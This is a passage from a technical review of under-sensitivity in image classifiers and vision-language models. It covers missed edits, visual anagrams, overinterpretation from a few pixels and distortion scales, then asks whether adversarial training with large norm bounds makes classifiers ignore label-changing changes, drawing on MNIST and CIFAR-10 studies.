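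| What made the decision | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The complete model | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The complete model did no better on the animals than guessing, which would be right half the time, and it answered "four" for 99.4% of those with five legs. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the change but the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. The information still seems to be present at the last layer, so the main failure comes when the model turns that layer into an answer.

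This conclusion may be too strong, because an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones. The probe may have learned to recognise traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. Testing it on four-legged animals that had been through the same editor would help rule this out. The rectangles don't have this problem, and they show that the encoder can represent a small difference in number. But the complete model also did poorly on rectangles, for which it had no familiar answer to repeat, so part of the problem is probably that it counts poorly in general.

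Both explanations could be right for different systems and different details. Tong and colleagues' own tests of encoders suggest that SigLIP handles number better than the original CLIP. SigLIP matched 33% to 40% of the pairs that differed in number with the right descriptions, compared with 20% for CLIP, though each figure comes from only 15 pairs. A missed-edit rate for the whole system doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model is at fault. This makes no difference to someone relying on the answer, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the system, because a better encoder won't help if the language model ignores its output.

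### The same patches in a different order

Encoders trained with captions can do very well when a change affects an object's overall shape. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures from nine animal categories. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square patches, rearranged to show different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. A classifier that relied only on the texture inside each patch couldn't tell the two pictures apart.

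The score is the share of pairs in which the model names both animals correctly. Guessing would score about 1.2% (1/81). Among the 86 models tested, ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ordinary labels scored 23.6%, while a SigLIP transformer of the same size scored 77.8%, though their ImageNet accuracies were nearly the same (76.4% and 75.0%). The best models approached human performance.

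Some of the information could come from the joins between patches, which do change. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks that can combine information only within small areas of an image. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the joins alone don't seem to be enough.

A model can fail a pair by giving the same answer twice, which suggests it missed the edit, or by giving two different answers, at least one of them wrong. To get a missed-edit rate from the same pictures, we would keep only the pairs whose first picture the model got right and count how often it repeated that answer for the second.

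The models' internal responses give better evidence of insensitivity to shape. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches produce more similar responses than a wolf and an elephant made from different patches, even in the last layer. In a high-scoring EVA-CLIP model, this extra similarity disappears by the last layers, where two wolves made from different patches produce more similar responses than a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches. Models with higher scores tended to be less affected by shared patches, with a correlation of −0.70. Training models to withstand standard attacks made them favour shape over texture in a separate test but did not change their anagram scores.

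The SigLIP and EVA-CLIP families are among the best at this task, but versions of both matched fewer than 40% of pairs in Tong and colleagues' test of encoders, which covers smaller details such as the direction an animal faces. A model can therefore be sensitive to an object's overall shape but under-sensitive to its orientation, and a single under-sensitivity score would hide that difference.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

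A model can also keep its answer after a change that leaves almost nothing people can recognise. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed 95% of the pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs, leaving about 51 of 1,024. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its prediction.

| Network | Accuracy on full images | On the selected 5% of pixels | On a random 5% of pixels |
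|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who tried to classify 100 images showing only the selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for full CIFAR-10 images in an earlier study.

Carter and colleagues found that on ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of only 9% of each image to be at least 90% confident. These pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A network that recognises pizzas by their plates may keep its answer when someone serves a different dish on the same plate, which would be a missed edit in ordinary use. They didn't test such swaps, but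 their results could help in choosing which ones to try.

The remaining pixels come from real photographs, but they were selected by a search tailored to one network. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random instead, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they were selected for one ResNet18 and shown to another, the second was only 25.8% accurate. So the result doesn't mean that networks usually make no use of 95% of an image.

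Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels contain real patterns in the data. Their evidence is that new networks trained only on such pixels classified new images, reduced in the same way, about as well as networks trained on full images. However, the first network had access to the whole image when it selected the pixels, so their positions may reveal its prediction. A new network could learn to use those positions instead of a pattern that was useful in the original photograph.

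Like late-layer metamers, most of these reduced images are unrecognizable to people, so they don't show that a network would miss a change from one object to another. An adversarially trained network also made confident predictions from a few pixels, so resistance to small changes doesn't prevent such predictions.

### How much distortion is too much?

Blur, noise and low contrast could also affect a camera in use. Their strengths aren't comparable, because a blur setting of 5 has nothing to do with a contrast setting of 5. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put such distortions on a common scale based on how hard they make recognition for people. They convert each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out differences close to 100%, and compute

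score = (mean for distorted images − mean for clear images) / (standard deviation for clear images).

On clear images, people averaged about 2.14 on the converted scale (89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 50% has a converted value of 0, so its score is (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6. Xu and colleagues divided the distortions into four groups by score. They ranked the models without the most severe group, in which people did no better than guessing.

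The same rule would help when choosing images for a missed-edit test. If people can't recognise an object after a distortion, they can't say what the right answer has become. Edited images that people still identify reliably make a better test, and grouping them by difficulty would keep a few nearly impossible images from dominating the result.

Some models recognise distorted images better than people do. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that those models use features that people don't use or rely on less. Keeping the same answer when people can no longer see the object doesn't by itself show under-sensitivity, because a model that correctly distinguishes many distorted objects must still be responding to differences between them. This resilience is useful if the task is to identify what was in front of the camera. It becomes a fault if the model also keeps its answer when the object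 itself changes, which accuracy on distorted images doesn't measure.

Comparing errors gives more information than comparing accuracy. If two observers are each right about 80% of the images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree in this sense on 84%, their error consistency is

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

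A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models with people. The errors of older convolutional networks, such as ResNets, were more human-like than those of vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less human-like under severe distortion. Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. People agreed with one another more than almost any model agreed with them. Images that people get right and a model gets wrong are good places to look for under-sensitivity, although differences in errors don't prove it.

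### Average failures and worst cases

A missed-edit rate is an average over a chosen set of edits, so a different mix of subjects would change it even if the model stayed the same. GPT-5's overall accuracy of 31% on altered objects, for example, doesn't match its accuracy on either chess pieces or legs.

The rate also gives no guarantee against an attacker. Suppose a seller of counterfeit shoes wants an inspection system to accept a slightly wrong logo as genuine. If the system misses 5% of such changes and each attempt is independent, the seller has a 51% chance of success within 14 attempts and a 95% chance within 59. Real failures tend to cluster, so a seller who knows which details the system misses may need only one attempt. Even if the rate is zero on a fixed set of edits, a targeted search could still find a change the system misses.

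## Does training against standard attacks make classifiers more under-sensitive?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when an image changes slightly. This reduces over-sensitivity, but it causes under-sensitivity if the classifier also learns to keep its answer when the change should alter it. There is good evidence that this happened to handwritten-digit classifiers trained with very large norm bounds. For photographs and the usual bounds, the evidence is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

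### A linear example

Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the possible trade-off with a linear map, which multiplies the input by a matrix. Take the matrix diag(1, 0.01), which keeps the first input value as it is and divides the second by 100. A change of 1 in the first value moves the output by 1, but it takes a change of 100 in the second value to do the same. The factors 1 and 0.01 are the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks inputs along perpendicular directions. Their ratio is the condition number:

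κ = σ_max / σ_min = 1 / 0.01 = 100.

Multiplying the matrix by 100 gives diag(100, 1). The second value now has a normal effect, but a change of only 0.01 in the first moves the output by 1. As long as the condition number stays at 100, the map must be very sensitive in one direction or very insensitive in the other. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this an inescapable compromise.

But training can change the condition number. Replacing 0.01 with 1 gives diag(1, 1), which is 100 times more sensitive in the weak direction and no more sensitive in the strong one. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out that a matrix's largest and smallest singular values are in general independent. The example also comes from regression, where every part of the output matters, whereas an image classifier has to ignore most directions, and often should. The example therefore illustrates the trade-off but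 doesn't prove that it applies to classifiers.

Under-sensitivity and over-sensitivity can also have the same cause. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with another classifier for the two-spheres task, which ignores some of the coordinates. An attacker can move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction, and can also slide any point on the outer sphere along it until the prediction flips. A classifier that uses every coordinate has neither fault, so fixing one doesn't have to make the other worse.

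### When the norm ball contains another digit

Tramèr and colleagues make a more general argument. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into a readable image of another class. Suppose a model correctly labels x as "3" and gives the same label to every image in the norm ball, the set of all images within ε of x. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an image that people would call something else, such as a 5. The model also labels that image "3", so it is under-sensitive.

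The proof assumes only that the prediction is constant over the whole ball and that the oracle assigns some image in the ball to another class. It holds for any norm and any training method.

Choosing an ε below ε*(x) avoids this error, but the model can still be over-sensitive. Some images of the same 3, such as a shifted copy, may be further from the original than the nearest 5 is. These images lie outside the ball, so robustness within it doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise them. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training for robustness within a norm ball can't prevent both under-sensitivity and over-sensitivity unless the norm matches human judgement. They also show that finding a distance measure that matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

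However, a ball that is too large forces the model to err, whereas a small one only leaves errors possible. A perfect classifier would have neither fault, and would be robust around each image only as far as that image's own ε*(x). The argument therefore applies to a large, fixed radius, not to robustness in general. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to convert into each other than others, which makes a single radius hard to choose.

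Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that first converts its input to pure black and white, setting pixel values above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. MNIST digits are nearly black and white already, so this step erases most ℓ∞ changes and makes the classifier very robust to them. It also erases dark grey strokes that people can see. In their example, two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 become identical after the conversion.

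### Making digits that change their label

To test real models, the researchers needed altered digits that stayed within a norm bound but that people would relabel. They made them as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training images of the other digits, and find the result closest to the 8, such as a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
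4. Apply different combinations of these clusters to the 8, and use a network trained to generate digits to judge which results look like real ones.

The last two steps remove changes that don't help to turn the 8 into a 3, and they halved the number of altered pixels on average. This version limits the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 norm), and successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. For the ℓ∞ version, the researchers chose a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 when starting from a 1, and moved each pixel's value towards the target's by at most ε. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand.

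This procedure does not use a classifier, so the same images can test every model. An attack tailored to one model might expose more failures.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues report how often the alterations changed people's answers:

| How the image was made | Limit on the change | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | Few pixels (ℓ0) | 55% |
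| Automatically | ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatically | ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 88% |

The first two figures may be too high. Tramèr and colleagues describe 55 of the 100 ℓ0 images as relabelled, 34 as unchanged and 18 as lacking a consensus, which adds up to 107. A table in the 2019 paper also gives 55% and 21%, but according to its text, at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for only 48 and 14 images respectively. The larger figures probably include images for which the most common answer was new but fewer than 70% of people chose it.

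### How the robust models did

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often each model agreed with people about the relabelled images.

| Model | ℓ0 images | ℓ∞ of 0.3 | ℓ∞ of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 bound of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust model for black-and-white digits | 47% | 0% | 8% |

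All the robust models did worse than the ResNet-18, but the samples are small. There were only 21 relabelled images at an ℓ∞ of 0.3, so 33% is only 7 images. The choice of undefended network also matters. The undefended network in the 2019 paper matched people's labels on 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images, which is no better than the model trained at 0.3.

A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design with ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4 and found that those trained with larger bounds agreed less with people about the altered digits. Even networks trained with small bounds agreed less than the undefended one. The norm-ball argument can't explain this last result, because the altered digits lie outside those smaller balls. Training seems to make networks under-sensitive to changes larger than the training bound, while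 barely making them robust to such changes. A network trained at 0.3 kept the correct label for 92% of digits under a standard attack of that size, but for only 7% when the attack could use 0.4.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues built a certified model, one mathematically proven to label at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the introduction to Tramèr and colleagues' paper). On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change is one that leads people to reject that label.

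These figures depend more on the digit images than on the model. People relabelled 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a model that always kept the original label would agree with them on about 63% and 12%. Any other classifier equally robust at 0.4 would score about the same.

### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

The certified model can be this under-sensitive and still accurate because the test set contains nothing like the altered digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost black and white, which makes some otherwise poor cues useful. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even though it isn't what makes a digit an 8, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 doesn't destroy this cue.

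Tramèr and colleagues show how training could favour such cues. In a simplified version of their model, each input has two values:

- x₁ is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label.
- x₂ is +1 or −1, and in the tidy training data it almost always has the same sign as x₁.

With an ε slightly above 0.5, an attacker can flip the sign of x₁, so a classifier trained at that bound can't rely on it. Changes of up to 0.99 can't flip the sign of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ is therefore accurate and robust on the training and test data, but it ignores x₁, the only value that determines the label.

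This suggests training on more varied images, so that misleading cues stop working. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often. But those trained with large bounds still did worse than an undefended network.

### Are the usual bounds too large?

An ℓ∞ bound of 0.4 is very large for MNIST. An attacker can raise black from 0 to 0.4 and lower white from 1 to 0.6, which reduces the contrast from 1 to 0.2. The usual bound for CIFAR-10, 8/255, would reduce it only to 0.94. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which researchers had trained models to withstand sizeable changes. They expect other tasks to show the same trade-off as models become more robust.

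Their ℓ∞ examples from photographs also exceed the usual bound. They cite studies in which a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain print, 25/255 reliably misleads people about CIFAR-10 images, and 32/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. A trade-off at those sizes doesn't show that there is one at 8/255.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) offers another reply. It found that images of different classes in four datasets are much further apart than the usual ε. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate on the data and robust to changes smaller than r. One such classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. For an image in the data, the correct class scores 0 and every other class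 scores at least 2. A change smaller than r moves each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score.

This refutes the claim that accuracy and robustness on these datasets must conflict, but it doesn't rule out under-sensitivity. The distances were measured only between images in a dataset, which doesn't include the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. If one of those digits lies within r of its original, the constructed classifier gives it the original's label and is under-sensitive. The separation of classes is reassuring only if ε is also smaller than the distance at which people would relabel an image.

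The proof also doesn't show which classifier training will produce. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work well on new images, and that the amount of training data matters a lot. Training on too few images could fail to find the robust classifier that people would prefer, even if it exists.

Another possibility is to change adversarial training itself. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) developed a version that aims to reduce excessive margin. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest point where the model's prediction changes. If excessive margin makes models ignore important changes, reducing it should make them less under-sensitive.

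One of the robust CIFAR-10 networks that Balasubramanian and colleagues tested was trained this way. Its triangle confidence was 0.873, compared with 0.888 for a network trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. The two networks had the same average confidence on the source images, which makes them easier to compare. The difference of 0.015 is in the expected direction but much smaller than the variation between images. Triangle confidence also doesn't measure whether people would relabel the images, so this is weak evidence that reducing the margin helps.

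### Do people still see the original object at 8/255?

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested whether attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 bound preserve images' labels. They trained a model that correctly classified a then-record 73.71% of the test images under AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images the model got wrong.

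The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of these four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the full test set of 10,000. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same label as the model instead of the original one. The rest showed no clear object.

An oracle would class the unclear images as garbage. That leaves about 280 images, just under 3% of the test set, that seem to have a new label. Some changes within 8/255 can therefore alter the true label, and a model robust to all changes of that size would have to be under-sensitive, consistent with the norm-ball argument.

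But these images don't show that the tested model was under-sensitive. It changed its answer on any image it had labelled correctly before the attack, and so did most of the people. The benchmark counts this as an error only because it still uses the original label. A future model could improve its benchmark score by keeping that label, which would make it more under-sensitive.

The images that the model got "right" are a better place to look for under-sensitivity, because an attack could have changed what people see without changing the prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't show these 7,371 images to people but assumed that people would label them all correctly, which gave an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. The assumption may be roughly right, because AutoAttack tries to change the model's prediction rather than how an image looks to people. A search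 like the one for MNIST would be a harder test.

The estimate of 280 images is uncertain. Only three people judged the images, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misjudge some of them even without an attack. The model's ordinary accuracy was 93.68%, so it had misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images before the attack. The judges' answers for those images may reflect an unclear original.

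The result also applies only to attacks on very robust models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks made for robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks made for ordinary ones. This makes sense because faint noise is enough to fool an ordinary network, while an attack on a robust one may have to change something people notice.

Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in training can also create invalid images. If so, adversarial training would teach a model to keep calling an image a horse after it had started to look like a deer, which would directly cause under-sensitivity. They recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that preserve the true label. Removing the 727 invalid images raises their model's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

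### Why the measures disagree

Robust models do worse on the relabelled digits, and some stay confident over wider regions around a photograph. Yet people find robust models' metamers easier to recognise. These results are compatible because a model can ignore more overall while matching more closely what people ignore.

Suppose we make 1,000 changes to a photograph, of which people consider 600 irrelevant and 400 important.

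| Model | Irrelevant changes ignored | Important changes ignored | Total ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Robust | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The robust model in this invented example ignores more changes in total, but it is less under-sensitive because it ignores fewer important ones. Triangle confidence is closer to measuring the total, since nobody sorts the mixed images by whether people would relabel them. Human recognition of metamers is closer to measuring agreement with people, so neither measure can replace the other.

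The measures also differ in what they hold constant. A model's label can stay the same while its scores change a lot, for example when its scores for "3" and "5" go from 5 and 1 to 3.0 and 2.9. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that two images with different true labels but nearly the same class scores are hard to find for robust models. They don't regard this as a contradiction, because their attack only requires the final label to stay the same. Similarly, a metamer has to match a whole layer's response, so recognisable metamers don't guarantee that the label will change when it should.

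Even when human recognition is the standard, the result depends on where in the network researchers search. Tausani and colleagues found an advantage for a robust ResNet-50, but it shrank when they stretched deeper layers. Adversarial training may therefore make a model treat pixel changes more like people do without doing the same for more abstract changes.

The newest evidence suggests that robustness and lower under-sensitivity can go together. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the images to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network reached that confidence, and repeated this to collect many samples. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy with the participation ratio,

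d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

For a normal CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks, d tended to fall as robustness rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust ones. For natural images of a single class, d is only about 10. So even the most robust networks were confident about far more varied images than people would accept, and most of their samples still looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only in the more robust networks, and only for the classes with the lowest d, such as deer (80) and dogs (133) in a network with 71% accuracy under attack.

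Salvatore and colleagues argue that this also explains robustness. In a simplified model where the confident images form an ellipsoid, each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. A class that occupies fewer dimensions is therefore harder to reach with a small change. On this account, a network becomes more robust by being confident about fewer kinds of image, the opposite of the trade-off Tramèr and colleagues describe.

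The measurements are less conclusive than they seem. The starting noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and a normal network becomes confident after only a tiny change to it. The resulting samples stay close to the noise, so the normal network's high value partly reflects over-sensitivity. The 90% threshold is also much stricter for robust networks, which are usually only 60–70% confident on photographs they classify correctly. At a lower threshold, their confident regions might occupy more dimensions.

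These results are also compatible with high triangle confidence. A triangle is a two-dimensional slice that starts at a real photograph, and a network can be confident across the whole slice even if its confident images occupy few dimensions overall. To compare under-sensitivity directly, researchers could show people a set of altered photographs, ask which changes matter, and count how many of those changes the normal and robust versions of a network each ignore on the same set. They would need to include changes inside and outside the training bound, since the MNIST results suggest that under-sensitivity can extend beyond it.
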